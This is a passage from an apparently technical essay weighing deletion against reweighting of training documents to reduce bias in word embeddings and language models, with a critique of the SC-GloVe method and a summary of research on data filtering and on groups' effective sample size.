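The effective sample size of the whole corpus can also hide a large loss in one part of it. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) calculates effective sample size separately for treated and untreated groups, and the same calculation works for documents on any subject. Weighting has its clearest advantage in precision when the affected documents are concentrated in one subject. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 documents are about astronomy, and someone deletes 40 of those and nothing else. The corpus keeps 96% of its effective size, but astronomy keeps 20%. If those 40 documents are instead given a weight of 0.5, the corpus keeps 99% and astronomy keeps 90%.

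Too little data about a group of people can itself make a model treat them unequally. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a classifier's average error for each group into three parts. *Noise* is the error that no model could avoid with the information available. *Bias*, in a statistical sense unrelated to the bias metrics above, is the error of a model too rigid to fit the group. *Variance* is the error that arises because another training sample would have produced another model. More data reduces the variance, and Chen and colleagues describe the error for group $a$, with $n_a$ training examples, by the curve

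$$\text{error}_a \approx \alpha_a\, n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a$$

Here $\delta_a$ is the part that remains no matter how much data there is. The curve is steep for small groups and nearly flat for large ones. With invented values of $\alpha_a = 1$ and $\beta_a = 0.5$, deleting 50 examples from a group of 100 raises the first term from 0.100 to 0.141, while deleting 50 from a group of 10,000 raises it from 0.01000 to 0.01003.

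Chen and colleagues experimented with adding data instead of deleting it. In one experiment, a model predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and it missed high earners more often among women than among men. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut that gap by 40%. In another, a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews and made larger errors for books by women. They estimated that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender might close the gap completely.

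Sample size doesn't explain every gap, though. When a model predicted deaths in intensive care, its error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, while white patients made up 70.8%. Still, where variance causes the gap, deleting a group's data increases the error for that group. Removing text about a small group to improve a bias metric could therefore make the model less accurate for that group.

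### Capability

The strongest evidence that discarded text has value comes from research on quality filters. Developers of language models usually train on a small, cleaned part of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether the cleaning helps when computing power is plentiful. They drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the archive and compared it with five filtered versions of the same pool:

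| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these filters and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

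Mohri and colleagues trained models of several sizes on each version, often going through the same text many times, and measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner text. Small models did better with filtering. At 15 million parameters, the first four filters in the table showed no sign of losing their lead, even after 100 billion tokens of training. At 330 million parameters and above, training on the unfiltered pool eventually beat all five filters. The DCLM-Baseline version had only about 14 million tokens, so they also tested it with 100 million, and the pool still won with a large enough model and enough training.

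A model with 330 million parameters improved when its training data included extra web pages, even though their words had been shuffled into random order. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" together, so the model can learn that they are connected. Learning which words appear together can also make a model more biased, and these experiments didn't measure bias.

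Larger pools required much more training before the unfiltered version outperformed RefinedWeb. With a billion-parameter model, this took about one pass through a 670-million-token pool, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten passes through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating from these crossing points, Mohri and colleagues forecast that a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would beat RefinedWeb at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and the forecast extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested. They expect filtering to remain worthwhile when less computation is available.

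These results are weak evidence against deleting biased documents. The filters select for quality, not bias, and they remove between 50% and 98% of the text, while deletion aimed at one bias metric may remove less than 1%. Mohri and colleagues also tested only full weight and deletion, not intermediate weights.

Their theory of when filtering helps is more directly relevant. Suppose a fraction $P$ of the training examples that bear on a question give the right answer. Let $r$ be the share of wrong examples that survive the filter divided by the share of right examples that survive it. In their simplified model, filtering reduces the error on that question by

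$$-\log\bigl(P + (1-P)\,r\bigr)$$

The filter helps if $r$ is below 1 and hurts if $r$ is above 1. A perfect filter, with $r = 0$, gains 0.69 when half the examples are wrong but only 0.05 when 5% are. Wrong answers seem to be rare on the web, at least for the school and university subjects that Mohri and colleagues checked, where documents supporting the right answer outnumbered those refuting it by more than ten to one. The Strand obituary gives no wrong answer, so on this account deleting it can't improve a model's accuracy, and any benefit has to be an improvement on the bias metric.

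Two tests of targeted deletion found little damage to a model's other abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a language model with 6.9 billion parameters from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter deleted 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. They saw no loss in abilities unrelated to biology. But the filtered models trained on part of the remaining text twice to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens. The test therefore shows that the model didn't need the content of the deleted documents for those abilities, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of training on fewer tokens.

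In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, comparing the deletion of whole documents with the filtering of individual tokens. In token filtering, a classifier marks the medical words in each document, and training skips the loss on those words but keeps it on the rest. In one version, the marked words stay in the input as context. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. The first version amounts to giving part of a document a weight of 0.

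Filtering tokens removed more medical knowledge than deleting documents did, and it did less damage to neighbouring subjects. When the two methods made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered models were better at predicting biology papers. After token filtering with the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document deletion, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

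Medical content is easier to filter than a social association because it has its own vocabulary. A classifier can mark "catheter" wherever it appears, but "he" and "science" are each harmless and common, and the bias lies in how often they occur together. The results still suggest that a filter should remove the smallest unit that carries the problem. Differential bias can already score single paragraphs, so someone could delete one paragraph of an obituary and keep the rest.

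A model may also need some exposure to bad text before developers can correct it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter language models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The share from 4chan ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried several corrections, including *steering*, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it writes, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives the toxicity of the models' responses to one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

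| Training text | No correction | Weak steering | Strong steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 41.40 | 36.30 | 19.82 | 38.86 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.50 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 27.45 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic at first than the model trained without it, but much less toxic after correction. Li and colleagues attribute this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which gives steering a better target. Weak steering barely affected either model's ability to predict ordinary text, but strong steering reduced it more in the 4chan model. With supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on example prompts and responses, including the toxic data helped by less than two points. With steering, the benefit peaked when about 10% of the training data was toxic and shrank at higher percentages.

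By contrast, Rathi and Radford found that after being trained to refuse medical questions, models with the placeholder refused them about twice as often as unfiltered models did, without refusing many ordinary questions. Models trained after whole-document deletion refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford's explanation for the contrast with toxicity is that a model only has to notice words it was never trained on to refuse a medical question, while toxic text consists largely of words it knows from harmless contexts. A gender association is more like toxicity in this respect, so deleting every strong example of one could make it harder to correct later, but this is a guess because Li and colleagues tested only toxicity.

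### Coverage

Filters for offensive language can delete some kinds of text more than others. The best-documented case is C4, a cleaned version of the April 2019 Common Crawl that developers used to train several early language models. Its makers deleted every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words that others had drawn up to keep a search engine from suggesting them. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without this filter.

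A model trained on tweets estimated the dialect of each page. The word list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Much of the deleted text was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual, and other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage, were especially likely to be deleted.

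By their totals, the list cut C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%, but from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Anyone who reports only the share of documents deleted could understate the loss of text by a factor of about three.

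African American English was already scarce in C4 before the word list removed any pages. Only 0.07% of the final pages were in that dialect, and restoring the deleted pages would raise the share to about 0.11%. The word list removed a large part of this small amount, and Chen and colleagues' curve is steepest where data is scarce.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar imbalance in trained models. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reported the same kind of disparity.

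None of the four methods deleted documents from the original training data, but the cause that Xu and colleagues identified also applies to filters. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mislabel it as toxic, and many toxic comments attack minorities. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity.

More recent filters vary widely. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven of them on Common Crawl pages from August 2024 and counted the mentions of known people each removed. They use "post-colonial" to mean, roughly, people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

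| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
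| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Most filters for harmful content removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, but the toxicity and profanity classifiers removed less than 1% of any group's mentions. The two quality filters removed far more mentions, and more of men than of women. They were also poor at finding harmful text. The OpenWebText filter, which keeps pages that resemble those popular on Reddit, kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that another filter had flagged as harmful, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the remaining text. The study covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, and not those who are less well known.

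Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at mentions of whole groups. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people, because it contained no terms for transgender people. Two students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure may be too high for the web as a whole, since the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

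All these filters screen for offensive words or low quality. Deleting by bias score would remove other text, and what was lost would depend on the metric. Many of the highest-scoring documents on the science/arts metric are about male astronomers, so the corpus could lose more text on astronomy than on any other subject. On a metric that links an ethnic group's name to unpleasant words, news reports of attacks on that group would probably score high. Deleting them would lower the measured bias but also remove much of the corpus's information about the violence.

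### When size is a real objection

Losing data is a serious objection to deletion if nobody can supply similar text as a replacement and deletion removes either more than about 1% of all tokens in the corpus or more than about 10% of the tokens on any group, dialect or subject that the model needs to handle. These limits are judgements, chosen to keep the rise in standard errors to about 0.5% overall and 5% for any one group or subject. Small training sets, such as those for fine-tuning a language model, need stricter limits because errors rise faster there.

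C4's word list exceeded both limits, removing 21% of all tokens and 42% of the pages in African American English. Deleting 300 articles from Simple English Wikipedia comes close to the first limit, but before accepting that deletion, one would need to count the tokens and check how many of the encyclopedia's articles on scientists are among the 300. If a deletion stays within both limits, the lost data is a weak reason to prefer weighting, and a better reason is that weights allow finer control.

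## Scaling a document's word counts by its estimated bias

McGovern's method, Source-Critical GloVe (SC-GloVe), turns each document's estimated differential bias into a weight. With $\beta_k$ for the estimate of document $k$, the weight is

$$\lambda_k = 1 - \beta_k$$

Every document stays in the corpus. A document that adds to the bias gets a weight below 1, one that reduces it gets a weight above 1, and one with no effect keeps a weight of 1.

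### The procedure

The method needs the co-occurrence matrix $X$, a GloVe model trained on it, the four WEAT word sets, and the list of $\beta_k$, which come from the influence formula of Brunet and colleagues. It then goes through the corpus one document at a time:

1. Multiply the document's own counts by $\beta_k$ and subtract them from the full matrix: $X' = X - \beta_k X^{(k)}$. If $\beta_k$ is 0.04, this takes away 4% of the document's counts. If it is −0.04, the subtraction adds 4%.
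2. For each WEAT word in the document, use the influence formula to estimate the vector that training on $X'$ would have produced.
3. Store that vector in the model in place of the old one.
4. Go on to the next document. After the last one, compute the effect size again.

Brunet and colleagues use nearly the same loop to score documents, but they subtract all of a document's counts and discard each new vector after measuring its effect. McGovern subtracts only a fraction of the counts and keeps the new vector. The influence formula allows partial subtraction because, as Brunet and colleagues point out, it holds for almost any small change to the counts. Their retraining tests covered only the deletion of whole documents, though, so nobody has checked how accurate the formula is for partial weights.

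SC-GloVe never retrains the model. For each document, the first step starts again from the original matrix, while the changes to the vectors accumulate. A common word like "he" receives a small correction from every document that contains it, and each correction leaves out the reweighting of all the other documents. The sum should be close to the right answer as long as the corrections are tiny. Building the reweighted matrix $X_\lambda$ once and updating each WEAT word once would be simpler, and would take 32 updates for the science/arts test. Training GloVe again on $X_\lambda$ would be better still, because the vectors for the rest of the vocabulary could then change too.

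McGovern's procedure moves only the vectors of the words in the test. "Biology" isn't one of the eight science words, so its vector stays the same, and its association with men changes only as far as the vectors for "he", "man" and the other test words have moved. McGovern warns in her introduction that debiasing methods may only hide associations, and a method that edits only the test words is especially open to that objection.

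She also describes the ideal as a model that understands its own bias and can correct itself. SC-GloVe is more modest. The bias scores determine how far the vectors move, but the finished vectors contain no record of the scores, so someone who downloads the vectors couldn't tell which documents had counted for less.

### The reported drop in bias

McGovern tested the method on Simple English Wikipedia and averaged each score over ten trials. The last two rows of the table give Brunet and colleagues' average scores on what looks like the same corpus, and how much those scores varied between seeds.

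| | Science/arts | Instruments/weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size before SC-GloVe | 0.577 | 1.04 |
| Effect size after SC-GloVe | 0.461 | 0.964 |
| Drop | 0.116 (20%) | 0.076 (7%) |
| Baseline of Brunet and colleagues | 0.957 | 0.108 |
| Standard deviation across their seeds | 0.150 | 0.213 |

The score on the standard analogy test stayed at about 35%. It could hardly have moved, because the method can change only 32 vectors for one test and 100 for the other, out of 44,806. McGovern takes the stable score as a sign that the method changes only the offending vectors, but the method guarantees that by design. The result is little evidence of how real training on reweighted counts would change the vectors.

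Both drops are smaller than the standard deviation between single training runs. Each drop is a difference between two ten-run averages, though, and averages vary less than single runs, so the fair comparison is with the standard error of that difference. If the ten scores before and the ten after came from separate training runs, with the spread that Brunet and colleagues found, the standard error would be $0.150\sqrt{2/10}$, or 0.067, for science/arts and 0.095 for instruments/weapons. The drops would then be 1.7 and 0.8 standard errors, and neither would pass a conventional significance test. McGovern reports no standard deviations and leaves significance testing to future work.

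The evidence could be much stronger if the scores came in pairs. SC-GloVe edits a model that already exists, so one can measure the same model before and after the edit, and whatever its seed contributed to the score appears in both measurements and largely cancels. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the formula for the variance of an average difference over $n$ pairs:

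$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations before and after, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores across seeds. If the standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Applied to McGovern's drops, again with the spread from Brunet and colleagues, the formula gives:

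| Correlation between the paired scores | Science/arts drop, in standard errors | Instruments/weapons drop, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

With ten pairs, a drop needs to exceed about 2.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.9 would be enough for both tests.

Correlations that high do occur. Sharma trained a simulated government's tax policy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both versions, and found correlations ranging from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but from −0.097 to 0.018 when Sharma treated the runs as independent. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also recommends reusing each seed for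 both methods under comparison. Pairing should work even better for SC-GloVe, because the two versions share a whole trained model and differ in a few slightly altered vectors.

McGovern doesn't say whether her before and after scores come from the same ten models. If they do, a list of the ten differences would probably show whether the drop is real, but only for the edited models. A consistent drop in those models is close to guaranteed, because the method moves their vectors in the direction that the influence formula predicts will lower the score. A model trained afresh on the reweighted counts might not show the same drop, and a test of that would again have to account for variation between training runs.

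The difference between the baselines is harder to explain. McGovern lists the same number of documents and words, vector length, context window and number of passes through the data as Brunet and colleagues. Yet her baseline is 0.38 lower for science/arts and 0.93 higher for instruments/weapons. With ten runs on each side, these gaps are roughly 6 and 10 standard errors, so the seeds can't account for them. The only difference in the published settings is the minimum number of times a word must occur, which is 20 for McGovern and 15 for Brunet and colleagues. But both report a vocabulary of exactly 44,806 words, so one of the minimums is probably a misprint. Some unreported difference in the training or scoring must have shifted the effect size by at least three times as much as SC-GloVe did.

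McGovern didn't compare her method with deletion either. The nearest available figure is from Brunet and colleagues, who cut the science/arts effect size by 40% by deleting ten documents from the encyclopedia. SC-GloVe reweighted the whole corpus and cut the effect size by half as much.

### Why these weights do so little

The small drop is what the mathematics predicts. Suppose someone gives document $k$ a weight of $1-\gamma$, so that $\gamma$ is the fraction of its counts that they take away. Deleting the document lowers the bias metric by about $\beta_k$, so to first order, taking away a fraction $\gamma$ lowers it by

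$$\gamma\,\beta_k$$

McGovern sets $\gamma$ equal to $\beta_k$, so the reduction becomes $\beta_k^2$, which is far smaller than $\beta_k$ when $\beta_k$ is well below 1.

Deleting the ten documents lowered the effect size by 0.383, or 40%. If each document contributed equally, $\beta_k$ is 0.0383 and McGovern's rule gives each a weight of 0.962. With these weights, the predicted reduction is $10 \times 0.0383^2$, or about 0.015, which is about 1/26 of the reduction from deletion. The predicted reduction would be larger if the shares were unequal, but it would be only 0.147 even if one document accounted for the whole 0.383.

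SC-GloVe reweights every document, so the prediction for the whole corpus is the sum of all the squares. Brunet and colleagues measured the effect of deleting up to 300 of the documents that add most to the bias and up to 300 of those that reduce it most. If the effects add up and documents of similar rank have equal shares, the squares for these 600 documents total about 0.04. The other 28,744 documents should add very little, since each has a tiny effect. McGovern's reported drop of 0.116 is about three times as large. Unequal shares, her different baseline, or noise could explain the difference.

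The rule has two good properties. First, each adjustment changes the predicted bias score by $-\beta_k^2$, so every adjustment lowers the score, including the increases for documents that reduce the bias. For example, a document with $\beta_k = -0.03$ gets a weight of 1.03, which lowers the predicted score by 0.0009. Second, the weight changes are proportional to $\beta_k$, and no other set of changes with the same predicted drop in bias has a smaller sum of squares. This keeps the loss in effective sample size low. Because the $\beta_k$ are the slopes of the bias metric with respect to the document weights, McGovern's rule amounts to one step of gradient descent, the standard method of lowering a function by moving against its slope. The method is limited by the size of that step, which McGovern sets to 1 without giving a reason.

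A step size of 1 also makes the weights depend on the unit of $\beta_k$, which McGovern doesn't state. The Strand obituary's score of 0.38 gives it a weight of 0.62 if the score is used as a percentage, and 0.996 if it is first converted to an effect size. On the encyclopedia, the ten most influential documents average 4% of the baseline each, so percentages would give them an average weight of −3. McGovern most likely used effect sizes, because the published scoring algorithm returns a difference between two effect sizes and she describes the changes to the counts as slight.

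### Choosing the strength of the weights

One can also pick a set of documents, give all of them the same weight, and choose that weight to reach a target. The first-order rule makes this easy. If deleting the set changes the bias by $D$ and the target is a change of $T$, the weight is

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{T}{D}$$

Deleting the 100 highest-scoring documents from the encyclopedia changed the science/arts effect size by −147%, which reversed the bias. A change of −100% would bring the effect size to zero, so these documents' word counts should be multiplied by a weight of $1 - 100/147$, or about 0.32. The next table gives the corresponding weights for the other sets that Brunet and colleagues deleted. These figures assume that the effect size changes linearly with the weight. Neither Brunet and colleagues nor McGovern calculated such weights or trained a model with them.

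| Documents in the set | Change when deleted | Weight that halves the bias | Weight that brings it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40% | out of reach | out of reach |
| 30 | −57% | 0.12 | out of reach |
| 100 | −147% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 300 | −187% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Bias doesn't change quite linearly with a document's weight, because GloVe fits the logarithms of the counts. With a weight of 0.32, a set of documents loses 68% of its counts. If the set supplies a tenth of the count for some pair of words, the logarithm falls by 67% as much as it would if the set were deleted, close to the 68% that a linear relationship would give. If the set supplies half of the count, the figure is 60%, and if it supplies nine tenths, 41%. Such large shares are common for rare words, which account for much of the highest-scoring documents' influence. The weight that brings the bias to zero is therefore probably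 below 0.32.

The effect size is also nonlinear. It has a maximum, and widening the gap raises it less and less as it nears that maximum. This matters little here, because the answer changes only from 0.32 to 0.30 if the spread within each group stays constant and the gap shrinks in proportion to the counts.

A larger error can result if $D$ is predicted rather than measured. Brunet and colleagues measured the −147% by retraining models after the deletion. Koh and colleagues found that influence estimates for groups of examples are usually too small. If the formula had predicted −110% for the same 100 documents, the weight would be 0.09 and the real change would be about −134%, which would push the bias well past zero. It is safer to retrain once with the whole set deleted, calculate a weight from the measured change, and then retrain with that weight and one or two neighbouring values.

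Deletion can also be tuned, by choosing how many documents to delete. Deleting 30 documents changed the bias by −57% and deleting 100 changed it by −147%, so linear interpolation puts −100% at about 63 documents. Each document in that range accounts for little more than 1% of the baseline bias, while the score varies by about 16% from the seeds alone, so the extra precision of weights would be undetectable in this case. The practical difference is that deleting 63 documents loses all of their content, while giving 100 documents a weight of 0.32 keeps every word pair in them at a reduced count. Keeping that content matters most when the documents are the corpus's main source on their subject. When other documents cover the same subject, deletion is simpler and works about as well.

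An effect size of zero may also be the wrong target. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that the effect size can be zero while individual words still lean strongly to one side. Suppose "physics" and "poetry" each have a $g$ of 0.20, leaning towards the male words, and "astronomy" and "dance" each have −0.20, leaning towards the female words. The group averages are equal, so the effect size is zero, yet all four words have a gender association. Reweighting could easily produce this pattern, because rare words such as "astronomy" move furthest. The science average could reach the arts average because "astronomy" has moved past it, while "physics" and "chemistry" have hardly changed. Checking $g$ for each of the sixteen target words takes a minute and would reveal this.

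### Limits on individual weights

Giving every document in a set the same weight ignores the differences in their scores. A closer relative of McGovern's method keeps her proportional weights but adds an explicit strength $\eta$ and a lower and upper limit:

$$\lambda_k = \min\bigl(\lambda_{\max},\ \max(\lambda_{\min},\ 1-\eta\,\beta_k)\bigr)$$

McGovern's rule is the case $\eta = 1$ with no limits. The sum of squares from the encyclopedia is roughly 0.04, so bringing an effect size of 0.957 to zero would take an $\eta$ of about 24. The ten documents that add most to the bias would then get an average weight of about 0.08, and the ten that reduce it most about 1.7.

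The lower limit becomes necessary at this strength. Without it, any document with a $\beta_k$ above 0.042 would get a negative weight, and some of the top ten probably exceed that value, since their average is 0.038. A negative weight subtracts more counts than the document contains. If a pair of words occurs in no other document, the pair's matrix entry becomes negative, and a negative number has no logarithm. A lower limit of 0 prevents negative entries. A limit slightly above 0, such as 0.05, also keeps the pairs that occur only in that document.

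The upper limit is a matter of judgement. A weight of 10 would let a single article on estrogen research largely determine the neighbours of the rarer words in it. High weights also quickly reduce the effective sample size. Unlike adding new text, scaling up a document never creates a pair of words that the corpus didn't already contain, so the bias gradient still exists for every entry that changes.

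With limits in place, the predicted drop is $\sum_k (1-\lambda_k)\,\beta_k$, computed with the limited weights. It no longer equals $\eta$ times the sum of squares, because some weights stop changing once they reach a limit. The sum never falls as $\eta$ rises, so one can increase $\eta$ until the sum reaches the target. If the sum stops rising first, the limits are too tight for that target.

All of this applies to one bias metric at a time. McGovern names several metrics at once as a goal for future work. To first order, two metrics need only a little more algebra. Write $\beta_k$ and $\beta'_k$ for a document's scores on the two metrics and use the weight $1 - \eta\beta_k - \eta'\beta'_k$. The predicted drops are

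$$\eta\sum_k \beta_k^2 + \eta'\sum_k \beta_k\beta'_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta\sum_k \beta_k\beta'_k + \eta'\sum_k \beta_k'^{\,2}$$

Setting each expression equal to its target gives two equations for the two strengths. The shared term, $\sum_k \beta_k\beta'_k$, shows whether the corrections help or hinder each other. Suppose both sums of squares are 0.04 and both targets are a drop of 0.2. If the shared term is zero, each strength is 5. If it is −0.02, because documents that add to one bias tend to reduce the other, each strength must be 10. The weights then move further from 1 and reduce precision more.

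### Training further on selected sentences

*Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* pursues the same goal without a co-occurrence matrix. The researchers extended influence functions to cases where the quantity of interest, such as a WEAT score, differs from the training loss. After scoring the sentences in a corpus, they trained the finished model a little further. For sentences that amplify the bias, they took gradient steps that made the model worse at predicting them, which resembles lowering a document's weight after training. They took ordinary training steps on sentences that mitigate the bias, which resembles raising a document's weight above 1.

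They used a version of word2vec that predicts a word's neighbours, and a corpus of 180,000 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia edits. One sentence in each pair expresses a point of view, and the other is an editor's neutral rewording. They trained separate models on the two halves and corrected each for four WEAT biases:

| Test | Opinionated text: effect size before and after | Sentences used | Neutral text: effect size before and after | Sentences used |
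|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and career | 0.48 → 0.01 | 100 mitigating | −0.05 → −0.01 | 5 amplifying |
| Gender and mathematics | 0.52 → 0.10 | 100 mitigating | 0.66 → −0.02 | 100 mitigating |
| Gender and art | −0.43 → 0.01 | 100 mitigating | −0.82 → −0.11 | 1,000 amplifying |
| Race and pleasantness | 0.53 → 0.02 | 5 mitigating | 0.55 → −0.07 | 5 mitigating |

These changes are far larger than McGovern's. Six of the eight corrections used only mitigating sentences, so most of the improvement came from strengthening helpful text rather than weakening harmful text. An older method, which removes a "gender direction" from the vectors, did about as well on gender and career in the opinionated text. But it left the racial bias in that text unchanged at 0.53 and raised the racial bias in the neutral text from 0.55 to 0.71.

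The number of extra training steps controls the strength of the correction, much as $\eta$ does for weights. Between 10 and 100 iterations could neutralise the career bias in the opinionated text, while 1,000 reversed it, linking men with family and women with careers. The original training made 60 passes through the corpus. If an iteration is one pass through the selected sentences, 100 iterations correspond to a document weight of roughly 2.7 and 1,000 to a weight of about 18. This conversion is approximate because later training tends to affect a model more than earlier training.

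The correction overshoots because the helpful sentences are rarely neutral. One of the most influential for the mathematics test describes a programming language designed around storytelling, which is supposed to appeal more to female students. Repeating it builds up an opposite association, which eventually cancels the existing one and then exceeds it. Related biases also moved together, as when the correction for art neutralised the career bias. This suggests that the shared term in the two-metric formula is often positive for tests that use similar words.

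The model trained on the neutral rewordings had a stronger bias on three of the four tests, and only the career bias was weaker. The researchers give the example of a sentence about a man named Harris who left NASA "but he continued in research". An editor would find nothing to correct in it, but it still places "he" near scientific words. Two of the most influential sentences for the race test were definitions of Jewish self-hatred and Islamophobia that contained none of the test's names. The test's names typical of African Americans were closer to religious words than its European American names were, with an average cosine of 0.12 against 0.06, so text that connects religion with hatred affected them indirectly. Giving such sentences a low weight would reduce the influence of text that explains prejudice.

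To check that the sorting mattered, the researchers swapped the two groups of sentences so that training should increase the biases. The gender biases grew as expected, with the mathematics score in the opinionated text rising from 0.52 to 1.61. The race score should have risen too, but it fell from 0.53 to −1.72, and it also reversed in the neutral text. The researchers call this curious but don't explain it. The race corrections used just five sentences, and such large changes to so few may have moved the vectors well outside the range where a first-order estimate holds. The researchers also report only one score for each correction, with no variation across seeds, and report no test of whether the vectors still work for anything else.

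## Choosing weights for classifiers by group formula or by optimisation

Each training example for a classifier has a label (the answer the model should learn to give) and often a record of which group of people it concerns. The raw text used to train a word embedding has neither. With labels and groups, one can calculate weights by counting examples, without estimating any document's influence.

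Labels also make it possible to define bias by the classifier's predictions. Suppose the classifier answers yes or no. Write $\hat y$ for its prediction, $y$ for the label, and $a$ for the group, with yes and no coded as 1 and 0. *Demographic parity* requires the same share of yes predictions in both groups:

$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid a = 0) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid a = 1)$$

*Equality of opportunity* requires this only among the examples whose correct answer is yes:

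$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid a = 0,\, y = 1) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid a = 1,\, y = 1)$$

For each measure, the bias metric is the gap between the two sides.

The two measures can give different results for the same classifier. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified for a job, and a classifier accepts exactly the qualified people. Its gap in equality of opportunity is zero, but its gap in demographic parity is 20 percentage points. Closing that gap means accepting 20 unqualified women, rejecting 20 qualified men, or some mixture of the two, so accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, prove that this loss is the smallest possible. Starting from a perfect classifier, accuracy falls by at least the reduction in the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of the data.

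### Weights from a table of counts

Kamiran and Calders give every example with the same group and label the same weight:

$$\lambda(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

The numerator is the share of examples that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Overrepresented combinations get a weight below 1, and underrepresented ones get a weight above 1. Here are the weights for 1,000 invented sentences, where the group is the pronoun and the label is the subject:

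| Sentences | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he", science | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |
| "he", arts | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| "she", science | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| "she", arts | 300 | 0.67 | 200 |

Before weighting, 67% of the "he" sentences and 25% of the "she" sentences are about science. Afterwards, both shares are 50%. The totals for each pronoun and each subject stay the same.

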